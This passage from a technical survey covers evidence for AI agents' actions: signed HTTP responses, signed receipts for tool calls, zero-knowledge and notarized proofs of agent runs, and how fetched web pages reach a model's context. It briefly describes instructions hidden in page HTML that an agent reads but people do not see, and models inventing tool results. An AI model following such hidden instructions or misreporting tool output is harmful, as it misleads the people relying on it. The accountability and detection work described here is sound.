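Two internet standards from 2024 let a server sign a response without changing TLS or the page format. RFC 9530, *Digest Fields*, defines a header that contains a hash of the body. RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, defines how to sign selected parts of a message. A response's signature can also cover parts of the request.

Suppose the agent sends this request, with its API key in a separate header:

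```
GET /fares?from=GVA&to=LIS&passenger=adult HTTP/1.1
Host: api.tickets.example
Authorization: Bearer k7Q2
```

The site prepares the body `{"fare": 412, "currency": "USD"}` and computes its SHA-256 hash. It then writes out the parts it wants to sign, one on each line. Below, `BODYHASH` stands for the hash, written as text:

```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:BODYHASH:
"@method";req: GET
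"@target-uri";req: https://api.tickets.example/fares?from=GVA&to=LIS&passenger=adult
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req "@target-uri";req);created=1793620800;keyid="fares-2026"
```

The marker `;req` means that a value comes from the request. The last line lists the signed parts in order, gives the time in seconds since 1970 (here noon UTC on 2 November 2026) and names the key. The site signs these five lines and sends the response, where `SIGNATURE` stands for the result:

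```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:BODYHASH:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req "@target-uri";req);created=1793620800;keyid="fares-2026"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE:

{"fare": 412, "currency": "USD"}
```

To check the response later, the customer's software hashes the body, compares the result with the `Content-Digest` header, rebuilds the five lines and checks the signature with the site's public key. If the operator has changed 412 to 142, the hash doesn't match, and if it has also replaced the hash, the signature check fails. The operator can leave out the `Authorization` header because the signature doesn't cover it.

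The protection depends on which parts the site signed. Without the two `;req` lines, the operator could present a signed child's fare as the answer to a request for an adult fare. Similarly, if the site left `passenger=child` out of the signed query parameters, the operator could omit it when showing the request. If the agent had sent its question in the body of a POST request, the site would need to sign a hash of that body as well.

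RFC 9421 lets each application decide how the customer finds the key called `fares-2026`. A site could publish its keys on one of its pages, but the customer must be able to show later that the published key was the right one on the day of the purchase.

Chrome now supports using these headers to verify scripts. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) describes the feature, Signature-based Integrity, which three reviewers approved in August 2025 for Chrome 141. A web page that loads a script from another company can name the public key that must have signed it, and the browser checks the signature. Previously, a page could require a script to have a particular hash, which did not work for scripts that changed often. The developers of Safari's engine supported the proposal, while Mozilla had not taken a position.

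The feature protects a page from a tampered script and was not designed to preserve evidence for a customer. However, it gives companies that serve scripts a reason to run signing software and manage keys, and an API could use the same headers to sign its responses.

### Who holds the key when an agent uses a tool

Agents often reach a website or API through a tool server, a separate program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Many agents connect to these servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

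The MCP release of 28 July 2026 tightened the rules for checking whether a client may make a call and standardised how to trace a request through several systems. Siddique (2026) argues in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that neither change lets an outsider who distrusts the operator verify what happened in a tool call. The additions Siddique describes do not include signed tool results. The release also removed sessions, so any copy of a server can handle any request. Siddique concludes that evidence should now accompany each call, since no single component observes the whole exchange.

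Several projects already produce signed receipts for agents' actions. *Notarized Agents*, by the independent researcher Juan Figuera, compares them, and the table below groups some of them by who holds the signing key. All the descriptions except cMCP's come from Figuera, who is promoting his own design, Sello.

| System | Who holds the signing key | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | The operator |
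| Pipelock | A separate program beside the agent, which the operator runs | The operator |
| cMCP | A gateway in an enclave | Someone who breaks the enclave |
| Signet | The tool server, which signs its responses | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Sello | The service that the agent called | That service |

Receipts from the agent's side can catch mistakes, including tool results that the model has invented, but they can't settle a dispute in which the operator is a suspect. Moving the key to a separate program helps if an attacker takes over the agent, but not if the operator controls both programs.

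cMCP, an open-source project that Siddique presents as an answer to the gap, keeps the gateway's key out of the operator's reach. An agent sends its tool calls through the gateway, which checks them against a written policy and signs a record of which tools ran and what it decided. The record doesn't yet cover the tool server's own response, so it could prove that the agent called the fare tool but not that the tool returned 412. Siddique also warns about physical access to the hardware. An attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems.

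Signet comes closer to what the customer needs, because the tool server has its own key and signs its response. But Figuera marks it "no" for signing by the receiving party in his comparison table, which is hard to reconcile with his own description. The value of Signet's signature depends on who runs the server. If the ticket company runs it, the signature is the company's own. But an operator can also write a small tool server that calls the company's API, and that server's signature proves no more than the operator's log.

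### Sello: receipts from the service, encrypted to the owner

In Sello, which Figuera published in mid-2026, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log. In this example, the owner is the ticket buyer, and the operator is a company that hosts the agent.

The agent already needs an authorization token to show the ticket company that it may act for the buyer. Sello adds the buyer's public encryption key to that token, and the issuer signs the token with the key included. The company verifies the token, performs the request and encrypts the receipt with the buyer's key. The operator can't replace that key with its own without invalidating the issuer's signature. This protects the buyer only if the operator doesn't also control the issuer.

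The encrypted part of the receipt contains:

- an identifier for the agent, derived from the token
- the type of action, such as a tool call
- a SHA-256 hash of the input
- a SHA-256 hash of the output
- the result: success, error or denied
- the time, according to the service

The service can also add its own fields. The unencrypted part of the receipt identifies the service's signing key and the log that holds that key, and it contains a hash of the token. The service signs the complete package, which is 467 bytes regardless of the response's size.

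Anyone can add entries to the public log, which stores them in a Merkle tree. Independent witnesses sign the tree's top hash so that the log's operator can't secretly rewrite earlier entries. To reconstruct what the agent did, the buyer hashes the token, searches the log for receipts with that hash, checks their signatures and decrypts them.

Suppose the operator shows the buyer a response with a fare of 142 dollars. The buyer's software puts the text into the standard form that Sello requires, hashes it and compares the result with the output hash in the receipt. If the company sent 412, the hashes won't match. The receipt contains only the hash, so it doesn't reveal on its own that the price was 412. If the operator withholds the original response, the buyer can try hashing likely versions, but one unpredictable detail, such as a random session number, would make that hopeless.

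Sello also makes it harder for an operator to show only the query that suits it, which notarization doesn't prevent. The company logs a receipt for every query, so the buyer can see how many there were.

Figuera measured the cryptographic work on an Apple M2 laptop, using a simulated log on the same machine. The median time to create a receipt was 0.45 milliseconds, and 99 percent took less than about 1.5 milliseconds. Checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Checking in batches was slightly slower per receipt, but an owner could still verify 100,000 receipts in 32 seconds. These times exclude sending a receipt to a real log, which the service can do after it has answered the agent. Receipts require far less work from the service than any notarized session requires from an agent.

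Sello has several weaknesses, most of which Figuera describes himself. If the agent never calls a service that issues receipts, the log stays empty, and the buyer can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. An operator could also use a second token that the buyer doesn't know about. Figuera suggests requiring certain services to log regular signals, so that a gap would be noticeable, but admits the operator could block those too.

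The log could leave matching receipts out of its reply, and a Merkle proof wouldn't reveal this because it only shows that a given receipt is in the log. To guard against omissions, the buyer could download the whole log, or the service could send each receipt to several logs. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses for now, may not be able to search by token hash without additional software.

A dishonest service can sign a receipt for a response it never sent. If the ticket company returned a price of 142 to the agent but logged the hash of a response with 412, the receipt would wrongly incriminate the operator. To guard against this, Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, such as the airline and the payment company, but a simple price query involves only one service.

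The public parts of the receipts also reveal which services issue them, and anyone who holds a token can find all the receipts made with it. Every service the agent calls with a token receives a copy of that token, so the ticket company could learn which other companies the agent had contacted with it.

Finally, the buyer must know which key belongs to the ticket company. Sello uses a signed file that lists services and their keys, which Figuera calls a stopgap. Whoever maintains that file could list a different key under the company's name, so the buyer has to trust the maintainer too until Sello replaces the file.

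### What signing asks of a site

A site that signs a mistaken price will find it hard to dispute later. With Sello, only the owner can decrypt a receipt. This makes receipts awkward to use in court, because the simplest way to prove what one contains is to hand over the private key that also decrypts all the others.

Responses often pass through other companies, such as delivery networks, which may compress the body or change the headers before the agent receives them. A `Content-Digest` hash covers the body as sent, so the check fails if an intermediary compresses it afterwards. Chrome's feature uses the `Unencoded-Digest` header, which contains a hash of the uncompressed body. Signed HTTP Exchanges sorted headers into a fixed form before signing, so reordering them in transit did not break the signature.

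TLS-N assumes that nothing interrupts the connection between client and server. When a site uses a content delivery network, the TLS connection usually ends at that network's machines, so they would have to sign the response. The signature would then show what the network delivered, even if that differed from what the site had sent. Signing in the application lets the site sign the response before it reaches the network, as long as the site keeps its own key.

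A signature must also remain checkable after the site changes its keys. TLS certificates last for months, while a dispute may begin years later. An old key can leak, and whoever obtains it could sign a false response with any date. Ritzdorf and colleagues say that a proof should count only while its certificates are neither expired nor revoked, unless something else shows when it was made. To show the date, they suggest a timestamping service or a hash of the proof on a blockchain.

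Sello's log can supply that date because it records when each receipt arrived. The buyer rejects receipts that arrived after the service revoked its key. Someone who steals the key can backdate the time inside a receipt but not the time in the log. Receipts that the thief logs before the service revokes the key still pass. For ordinary signed responses, the operator would have to obtain an independent timestamp soon after each request, and it might not do so unless the customer insisted.

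With ordinary signatures, the operator may also have to show a customer more than the customer needs to see. With `Content-Digest`, proving the fare means showing the whole body, which might include a passenger's name and passport number. Sello's output hash has the same limitation. A site could avoid this by hashing each field separately with its own salt, as TLS-N does with chunks, and signing the list of hashes. Otherwise, to keep the other fields private, the operator needs a zero-knowledge proof about the body, which brings back some of the work that signing was meant to avoid.

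Getting services to sign at all is a more serious problem than any of these. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and sees three possible sources of pressure. Regulators could require receipts. The EU AI Act already requires logging the activity of high-risk systems and keeping the logs for six months, but an operator could comply with its own logs unless the Commission specified something stronger. Payment systems for agents could pay only services that issue receipts. Services that issue receipts might also charge more, if customers cared enough.

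Companies might also sign to protect themselves from operators. If the ticket site had signed its price of 412 dollars, it could have shown that the agent misread the response or that the operator altered it. This protection matters more as agents make more purchases and their mistakes lead to more refund claims. It appeals mainly to companies that expect to be in the right, and a shop that quotes different prices to different visitors has good reason not to sign.

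## 2025 to 2026: proofs attached to the runs of AI agents

Hardly any services sign their responses, so anyone who wants to check an agent has to rely on witnessed sessions or enclaves. Proving a single response also covers only part of what an agent does. The ticket agent sends the customer's instruction to a language model, queries the fare, sends the result back to the model and then buys the ticket, and the operator could falsify any of these exchanges. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to prove entire runs.

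### An identity document for an agent

Grigor and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published VET in December 2025. They assume that the operator is fully dishonest and controls the machine, but can't break standard cryptography or collude with the outside services that the agent calls, including the company that hosts the model. The customer who checks the agent may try to learn the operator's API keys or private prompts, so the proofs must be able to hide them.

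In their model, an agent consists of a core, usually a language model, and a set of tools. The core takes the conversation so far and returns some text and a list of tool calls. Each tool takes text and returns text. A trace lists the core's output, the tool calls and their results for every step of a run. A message is authentic if it appears in a valid trace of that agent, either as the core's output or as the input to a tool. For example, an order to buy a ticket would be authentic only if the declared agent had issued it during a run.

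VET declares an agent in an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the core and every tool with the information needed to check them. A shortened one for the ticket agent might look like this:

```
{"agent_name": "TicketBuyer",
 "core": {
   "model": "example-model-1",
   "endpoint": "api.model.example/messages",
   "injection_algorithm": "sha256:8a1f...",
   "parsing_algorithm": "sha256:c35d...",
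   "verification": {"TLSNotary": {"notary_public_key": "047b..."}}},
 "tools": [{
   "name": "FareLookup",
   "endpoint": "api.tickets.example/fares",
   "injection_algorithm": "sha256:52e0...",
   "parsing_algorithm": "sha256:b7d4...",
   "verification": {"ProxyTEE": {"tee_type": "IntelTDX",
                                 "enclave_public_key": "048f..."}}}]}
```

The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so an operator that changes the model, the ticket site or the notary gets a different identifier.

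The two "algorithm" entries are hashes of small programs. The injection program turns an input into a web request, and the parsing program extracts the result from the response. The customer's software runs the same programs. If the agent asked for an adult fare but the operator requested a child's fare, the request wouldn't match the injection program's output, and the check would fail.

Different parts of the agent can use different kinds of proof. In this example, a notary witnesses the calls to the model, and an enclave fetches the fares. The customer's software checks each proof and then checks that the pieces fit together as one conversation. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination withstands the attackers that every one of its parts withstands:

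Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool₁) ∩ … ∩ Adv(toolₙ)

Here Adv is the set of attackers against which a proof is secure. The notarized calls are secure against attackers who can't corrupt the notary, and the enclave's results against attackers who can't break the hardware. The whole run is secure only against attackers who can do neither. The number of proofs affects security much less. If an attacker can forge each proof with a probability of at most *ε*, the chance that any of 100 proofs is forged is at most 100·*ε*, which is still negligible.

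### Notarizing a long conversation

VET uses TLSNotary in MPC mode for calls to the model. The requests grow quickly, because each one typically has to contain the whole conversation so far. With 500-byte prompts and 1 KB answers, the 32nd request would be about 47 KB long.

An agent can send every request through one notarized connection, but TLSNotary has to prepare for a maximum amount of data before the connection opens, so the operator must guess how long the conversation will last. In the VET tests, preparing a connection for six rounds took about 9.8 seconds, and the connection could not carry more than six rounds.

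Grigor and colleagues instead open a new connection for each request. While the model answers one request, the operator's software and the notary prepare the connection for the next. Successive connections have capacities of *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on. Much of the preparation adds no delay, because the agent would have to wait for the model anyway. The total amount of text stays the same, since each request still carries the whole conversation.

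With short connections, the first preparation took about 1.5 seconds, and conversations ran to 32 rounds. Each message took 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 on the single connection, because the preparation for the next one was running at the same time.

### How much slower the agent becomes

Grigor and colleagues ran their tests on Google Cloud machines with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. Their own notary was about 5 milliseconds away over a connection of roughly 5 gigabits per second. Each round added a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. The table shows average times per message. The last column is the time in round 32 divided by the time for a direct call.

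| Model | Direct | Enclave relay | Notarized, round 1 | Notarized, round 32 | Ratio in round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s | 3.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s | 3.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s | 1.93 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s | 7.89 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s | 6.70 |

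The VET abstract gives the overhead as "typically under 3×". All five models are well below that in round 1, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well below it in round 32. Notarization added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for every model in round 32, so the ratio depends mostly on how fast the model answers without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a low ratio mainly because it is slow even without notarization.

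The claim is more accurate as an average over a whole conversation. A notarized session of 32 rounds took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times the 58 seconds that 32 direct calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 would take at 1.80 seconds each. The ratios in the table may also be somewhat too high, because the direct times come from a single short call, and a direct call that carried 32 rounds of conversation would probably take longer.

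The first-round times, however, appear to leave out the initial preparation. For a single notarized message, Grigor and colleagues give total times of 2.69 seconds with Mistral 3B and 2.93 seconds with Mistral 8B, 3.6 and 3.3 times as long as the direct calls. An agent that makes only one call has to wait for the preparation, because it has no earlier work to do in the meantime.

Longer conversations would widen the gap. At 1.5 KB per round, requests would exceed the notary's 64 KB limit after about 43 rounds, and a single long web page could exceed it on its own. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep requests short. They also tested on a fast connection, whereas uploading took most of the time in TLSNotary's tests on home connections, so an agent on a home laptop would wait longer than they measured.

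### VeriTrade: a trading agent that proves its decisions

To test VET on a realistic task, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that manages a cryptocurrency portfolio. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and signs of market sentiment from Polymarket, a betting site. It then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and places the order on the exchange CoW Swap. The agent submits its proofs with each decision, and anyone can inspect them in a simple viewer.

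VeriTrade fetches market data through an enclave relay on Intel's TDX hardware because the data is public. It notarizes calls to Claude because they contain an API key and perhaps a private prompt. Over 20 runs of each method, a decision took 4.20 seconds on average when a relay handled the call to Claude and 5.80 seconds when the call was notarized. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically, though it would matter to one that competes on speed.

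Even when every decision comes with a proof, the operator can still influence the result considerably, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Claude would recommend buying a certain token in one run out of ten. An operator who wants to buy it can ask 22 times and have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to buy, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate an agent's outputs. They leave to future work what they call host-independent autonomy, where the operator can't covertly steer the agent.

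An operator could also present last week's decision as today's, since VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is fresh. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or using a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes an unpredictable number. If a request had to include today's number, the operator couldn't have made the request last week. Their design covers only a single model that calls its tools in sequence, while many newer agents run several models in parallel. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can forge the notarized parts of a run.

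### Relays that read everything

VeriTrade's relay works much like Town Crier, and in the tests above it added at most 18 percent to a direct call.

The drawback is that the program in the enclave reads everything, including API keys and prompts. The site receives requests from the relay's network address instead of the operator's. Grigor and colleagues recommend relays for public data, such as share prices, partly because some attacks on enclaves let an outsider read secrets, such as passwords, but not change the results.

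Companies have built similar relays for other purposes. Brousseau's *TLS sessions from within TEEs* describes one at Turnkey, whose enclaves needed to fetch public keys from login services. Amazon's Nitro enclaves have no network access, so a program outside the enclave forwards the traffic, while the TLS connection ends inside it. The enclave has a signing key that survives restarts, and others can check the response later.

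AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests terminating TLS connections inside enclaves for MCP servers. This would help when the operator wrote the tool server itself, because an attestation would let the customer check which program produced the result.

Ritual, a blockchain project, presents TLS connections that end in an enclave as an improvement on zkTLS's trust model. TLSNotary's developers disagree, and a prominent case in 2026 was relevant to the dispute.

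### Peer's switch from zkTLS to an enclave

Peer has to confirm a payment before it releases any cryptocurrency. According to the Zero Knowledge Podcast, which interviewed Richard Liang of Peer, the service went from proofs about payment emails to zkTLS and then to an Amazon enclave. Peer, then called ZKP2P, already planned to add enclaves while its servers were still checking zkTLS proofs.

To confirm a payment now, the user's software obtains the enclave's attestation and public key. A browser extension reads the token that keeps the user logged in to the payment service and encrypts it with that key. The enclave decrypts the token, requests the payment record, compares it with the expected payment and signs the result. AWS documents a key service that can check an enclave's attestation before decrypting data for it. With such a check, Peer's staff can't extract the signing key from the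 enclave.

TLSNotary's developers quote Peer as saying that the service stores nothing and that the token stays in the enclave's memory for about a second. Liang calls this "ephemeral privacy". In a written explanation, Peer goes further, saying that "the privacy guarantees are identical to zkTLS, with better UX."

TLSNotary's developers object to the word "identical". In the earlier system, the user's token went only to the payment service. Now the user's device sends it out encrypted for the enclave, and the user depends on the attestation to know who can decrypt it. If someone compromised Amazon's attestation keys, they could present their own key as the enclave's. The user's software would then encrypt the token with the attacker's key, and the attack would go unnoticed because every signature would still verify.

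The objection also applies to the checks users can make today. Peer publishes software that compares the enclave's program with an expected hash. But when TLSNotary's developers wrote in June 2026, Peer had not yet released the program's source code, so a user could confirm that the expected program was running without knowing what it did. On a phone, Peer's own app would make the comparison, and the user can't easily tell whether it does.

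They also dispute how much time Peer could have saved. Peer's earlier figure of about thirty seconds came from an older proxy system, while TLSNotary's proxy mode takes less than two seconds in its own tests. The first figure is from a production service and the second is from a benchmark, so Peer might not have reached the same speed. The privacy argument also has a limit, because zkTLS hides a user's secrets only if its software is correct.

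TLSNotary's proposed compromise, which puts only the verifier in the enclave, seems to add only modest overhead. Grigor and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by running their notary in an Intel TDX enclave. A 32-round session took 152 seconds instead of 136, about 12 percent longer, and the text was still hidden from the notary.

### Who can touch the hardware

An enclave's attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. The TEE.fail attack, which Siddique described, extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems with cheap equipment. Anyone with an extracted key can falsely attest that the approved program is running.

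The attack needs physical access to the machine, but a dishonest operator could buy a server, extract its key and falsely attest that the standard relay had received a fare of 142 dollars from the ticket site. A customer who accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor could not detect this. Peer rents its enclaves from Amazon, so it can't attach equipment to them. Siddique's account also covers only Intel and AMD, not Amazon's Nitro hardware.

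The same weakness affects integrity as well as secrecy, which complicates VET's advice to use relays for public data. VeriTrade relies on Intel hardware for its prices, so an operator with an extracted key could feed Claude false prices and notarize the answer. The proof of Claude's decision would be genuine even though the prices were false. This doesn't contradict the composition theorem, which gives no guarantee against an attacker who can break one of the parts.

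### When the model's provider is the suspect

VET requires trust in the company that hosts the model. Some providers also run tools such as web search on their own servers and return the results with the model's answer. A notarized session with the provider proves what the provider sent, but not that the search tool visited the ticket site.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to guard against a dishonest provider, which could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises or make up a tool's result to steer what the agent does next. The system produces a short zero-knowledge proof that the provider ran the declared model correctly, from the input text to the output. It attaches a further proof to each tool result, using zkTLS for data from the web. For a tool that runs a program, it can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and proves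 that it did so correctly.

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and proving the computation for each token separately repeats much of the work. In a Transformer, the kind of network behind these models, the prediction at each position depends only on the text before it, so running the finished conversation through the network once reproduces every prediction. zkAgent proves this single pass, which covers all the model's steps.

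Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For a 512-token conversation, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds. That is 767 times as fast as an earlier system, zkGPT. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds instead of 4,361. They also report proving a run of a coding assistant in just under 100 seconds. These are the researchers' own figures, from a preprint. Proving takes longer for larger models, and current agents use models far larger than GPT-2.

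The provider would have to make these proofs itself, because it has the model's weights. The zkTLS part still needs a witness in the session between the provider and the website. If the provider runs that witness, a customer who distrusts the provider gains little from the proof.

### Proving a session from the client's own recording

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with no witness, mainly to tie an agent's actions to its program and owner. A zkVM proves that the registered program ran, and each proof includes a check of the previous one, so an operator can't drop or reorder steps in the middle of the chain.

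The program also needs data from websites and model APIs, but the zkVM can't connect to them. The client therefore records its own TLS session and gives the zkVM the recording and the session keys as private inputs. The zkVM checks the server's certificate, repeats the key derivation, decrypts the response and checks its authentication tag. It then publishes the server's name and a hash of the response. Lin and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the machine can't fake this without breaking TLS's cryptography.

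That claim is wrong, because the client doesn't need to break anything. In the ticket dispute, the operator could complete a real handshake with the ticket site and then forge the fare record, as it could with any saved session. It would give the zkVM the real handshake and keys along with the forged record.

Every check succeeds. The certificate belongs to the ticket site, the keys follow from the handshake, the tag is valid for the record, and the hash matches the false response. The zkVM has correctly proved that the keys from a session with the site decrypt a record containing 142, but the operator wrote that record.

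Lin and colleagues say the authentication tag prevents an attacker from changing the data after decryption. The tag would prevent this if the attacker lacked the key, but here the attacker is the client, which has the key. Chaining the proofs doesn't help either, since every later step would build on the false fare.

TLSNotary's developers warn about this type of design, which some people describe as zkTLS that runs entirely in the user's browser with no third party. The program could fix this by accepting a web response only with a notary's attestation and checking the notary's signature inside the zkVM. The proofs would then start from data a witness had seen, and the customer would have to trust the notary, as in VET.

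The rest of the design doesn't depend on this claim. If the inputs are genuine, the proofs show that the registered program processed them in the right order. But the proofs are slow to make. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, each turn of a conversation took 38 to 40 seconds to prove. Before the first turn, the system also spent 15 seconds proving that the owner's face matched a stored template and 31 seconds checking the agent's configuration. After three turns, the proof was 1.2 MB long and took 93 milliseconds to check. Lin and colleagues don't give a separate time for the TLS checks.

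### Receipts for a model that makes things up

Sometimes the customer trusts the operator and only worries that the model will misreport a result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses this case with NabaOS, a system that needs much less computation. It relies on the fact that the agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, makes the tool calls.

After each call, the runtime creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, and facts such as the number of results. It authenticates the main fields with HMAC, using a key that the model never sees. The model then labels each claim in its answer as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, or a report that nothing was found. The runtime compares the claims with the receipts. For example, if the ticket API returned 412 and the model's answer to the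 customer gave 142, the claim would not match the receipt.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages, and inserted an error in 1,200 of them. The system detected 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6 percent of wrong counts and 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. These rates apply to the six types of error he chose, and mistakes in real use may be harder to detect.

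Basu argues that proofs like zkAgent's take minutes and address the wrong question for a personal assistant. They can show that a model computed its answer correctly, but the answer can still be false. This objection is fair for proofs of a model's computation, but it doesn't apply to notarized sessions, which prove what a server sent so that the model's answer can be compared with it.

Like other receipts made on the agent's side, Basu's can't settle the ticket dispute, because the operator has the key and could forge them. HMAC uses the same key to make and check receipts, so a customer who received the key could forge them too.

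For agents whose tool calls the runtime can't observe, NabaOS fetches the web addresses in the agent's answer again and compares the pages. This caught 78.4 percent of invented addresses and added 200 to 500 milliseconds. A customer could do the same without the operator's help, so the check is useful even if the operator is dishonest. But it works only if the page hasn't changed, and a fare may well have changed by the time anyone checks.

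## From the proved response to the text the model read

A proof that a server sent a page covers the connection between that server and the operator's software, but the model reads whatever the software then puts into its context. That text can be nearly identical to the server's response for a short API reply, such as a fare, but it rarely is for a web page. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, ran 100 queries through a typical pipeline that fetched the top five search results for each. At the median, the pipeline processed 761 KB of HTML, the format in which sites write their pages, and passed 7.1 KB of text to the model.

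Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent looks up a supplier's bank details on the supplier's website and pays 8,400 euros into an account ending in 9026. The supplier never gets the money and says its page has only ever shown an account ending in 4471. The agent's operator insists that the page showed 9026.

### One page on its way into the context

A browser makes many requests to load a page. Hua and Xiao cite a median of about 3 MB and 70 to 77 requests for a desktop page. These requests often go to several hosts, and each host needs its own TLS session and therefore its own proof. If the account number is in the HTML, proving that one response is enough. If a script fetches the number from another address, the HTML contains only the place where it will appear, so the operator must also prove the response that supplied it.

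At least 39 percent of the 500 web addresses that Hua and Xiao sampled lost more than half their text when JavaScript, the language of web scripts, was turned off. A script's output can depend on the browser version, the clock and the visitor's cookies, so a customer who runs the same files again may get different text. The operator could run the browser in an enclave that signs the resulting text. It could also have the agent skip the browser and read the response that contains the bank details.

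A browser also hides some of what it receives. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested models on both the full HTML of each page and the text a person would see, because attackers can put instructions in the HTML that the browser doesn't display. An agent that reads the HTML would receive a hidden 9026, while the supplier's staff would see only 4471 on their screens. The record therefore has to show which version the agent read.

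Next, the software converts the page into plain text. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with a published library called Turndown. A converter that follows fixed rules gives the same output for the same page, so the operator can record a hash of the program, as VET does with its parsing programs, and the customer can run it again. The choice of converter can affect whether the text is usable. In Agent Ecosystem Testing, a set of published tests of agents' web tools, Anthropic's API tool turned one short page into usable text, but Claude Code failed on it because styling code swamped the content.

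Some systems use a model to extract the relevant text, and a customer who reruns the extraction may get different text. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) proposes a method that would be easier to check. The model only picks numbered parts of the page, and ordinary software puts those parts together. If the operator recorded the numbers, the customer could confirm that every word came from the page, though not that the model picked the right parts.

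Many tools then cut the text. Claude Code keeps 100 KB. The fetch tool in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, keeps 50,000 characters by default and marks the cut. *mimeo* (2026), a system that turns experts' published work into instructions for agents, has the same limit but can shorten long sources without warning. Menus and product lists can take up much of the text that is kept. In one long page from Agent Ecosystem Testing, 97.5 percent of the extracted text was boilerplate before the first heading. If a supplier's page gave an old account at the top and a correction further down, a proof of the response would contain both, but the model might have seen only the old one. The customer needs to know the limit to reproduce the cut.

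In some tools the main model never receives the page. Claude Code gives the converted text to a smaller model, which answers a question about it. By default, Strands Agents also has a second agent read the page and return an answer. The main model may then read "The account number ends in 9026", a sentence that no website sent. To connect that sentence to the page, the operator must also notarize the call to the model that wrote it, with the page text in the request and the sentence in the reply.

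Tools may also reuse text they fetched or summarized earlier. Claude Code caches what it fetches from each address for 15 minutes, and the agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) keeps summaries of page sections and reuses them until the sections change. The proof must then come from the session that originally supplied the text, even if that session belonged to an earlier task. Sometimes there is no session with the website. *mimeo* uses the excerpts in its search results instead of fetching the page if they already exceed 2,000 characters.

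When all the steps follow fixed rules, the customer can check a simple equation:

text given to the model = cut(convert(response))

The customer needs the whole response to run this check. If the operator wants to hide part of the page, it can instead run the two steps in a zkVM that also checks the notary's attestation, and prove that the steps produced the text.

### Comparing the page with the request to the model

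The operator can close much of the remaining gap by notarizing its call to the model as well. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Messages* describes an API for stateless conversations. Because the provider doesn't remember the conversation, the operator's software has to send the page text as part of a request. In Anthropic's API, it goes into a block like this:

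```
{"type": "tool_result",
 "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
 "content": "Payment details: account ending in 9026"}
```

The customer now has one proof of the supplier's response and another of the request to the model. The customer's software converts and cuts the response, then compares the result with the request's `content` field. If they match, the operator gave the model the text that the supplier's server sent. The provider's notarized reply shows what the model did next, such as calling the payment tool with account 9026.

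This argument is an inference from how the APIs work. It assumes that the provider passes the request to the model unchanged, and it can't show how much attention the model paid to any sentence. It also requires several other checks.

The customer has to see the whole request except secrets such as the API key. If the operator could hide its instructions to the model, those instructions might include "The supplier has moved to account 9026".

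The customer must also check the model's earlier replies. The operator's software sends these back with each request, so a dishonest operator could insert a reply in which the model claims to have confirmed the new account. To rule this out, the customer compares each earlier reply with the notarized response in which the provider sent it. Grigor and colleagues describe a consistency check for this purpose for VET.

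Finally, the payment must match the model's reply. Otherwise the operator could notarize a harmless conversation and pay according to another one.

The comparison gives less evidence when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets developers send only the new message and the identifier of an earlier response. A proof of that request shows the page text if it was new in the request, but not the rest of the context. To show the full context, the customer needs proofs of all the earlier requests and has to trust that OpenAI joined them correctly.

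Long conversations cause a harder problem. Once a conversation passes a set length, OpenAI's servers can condense it into an encrypted item that carries its key points forward but that people can't read. If the agent reads the bank details before this happens and pays afterwards, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account number the item contains. An agent can avoid the problem by fetching the page again just before it pays.

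The comparison is also unreliable for agents that work from screenshots, because the customer would have to reproduce the image exactly. If the operator runs the model on its own machine, there is no provider session to notarize, so the customer needs an enclave or a proof of the model's computation.

### When the provider fetches the page

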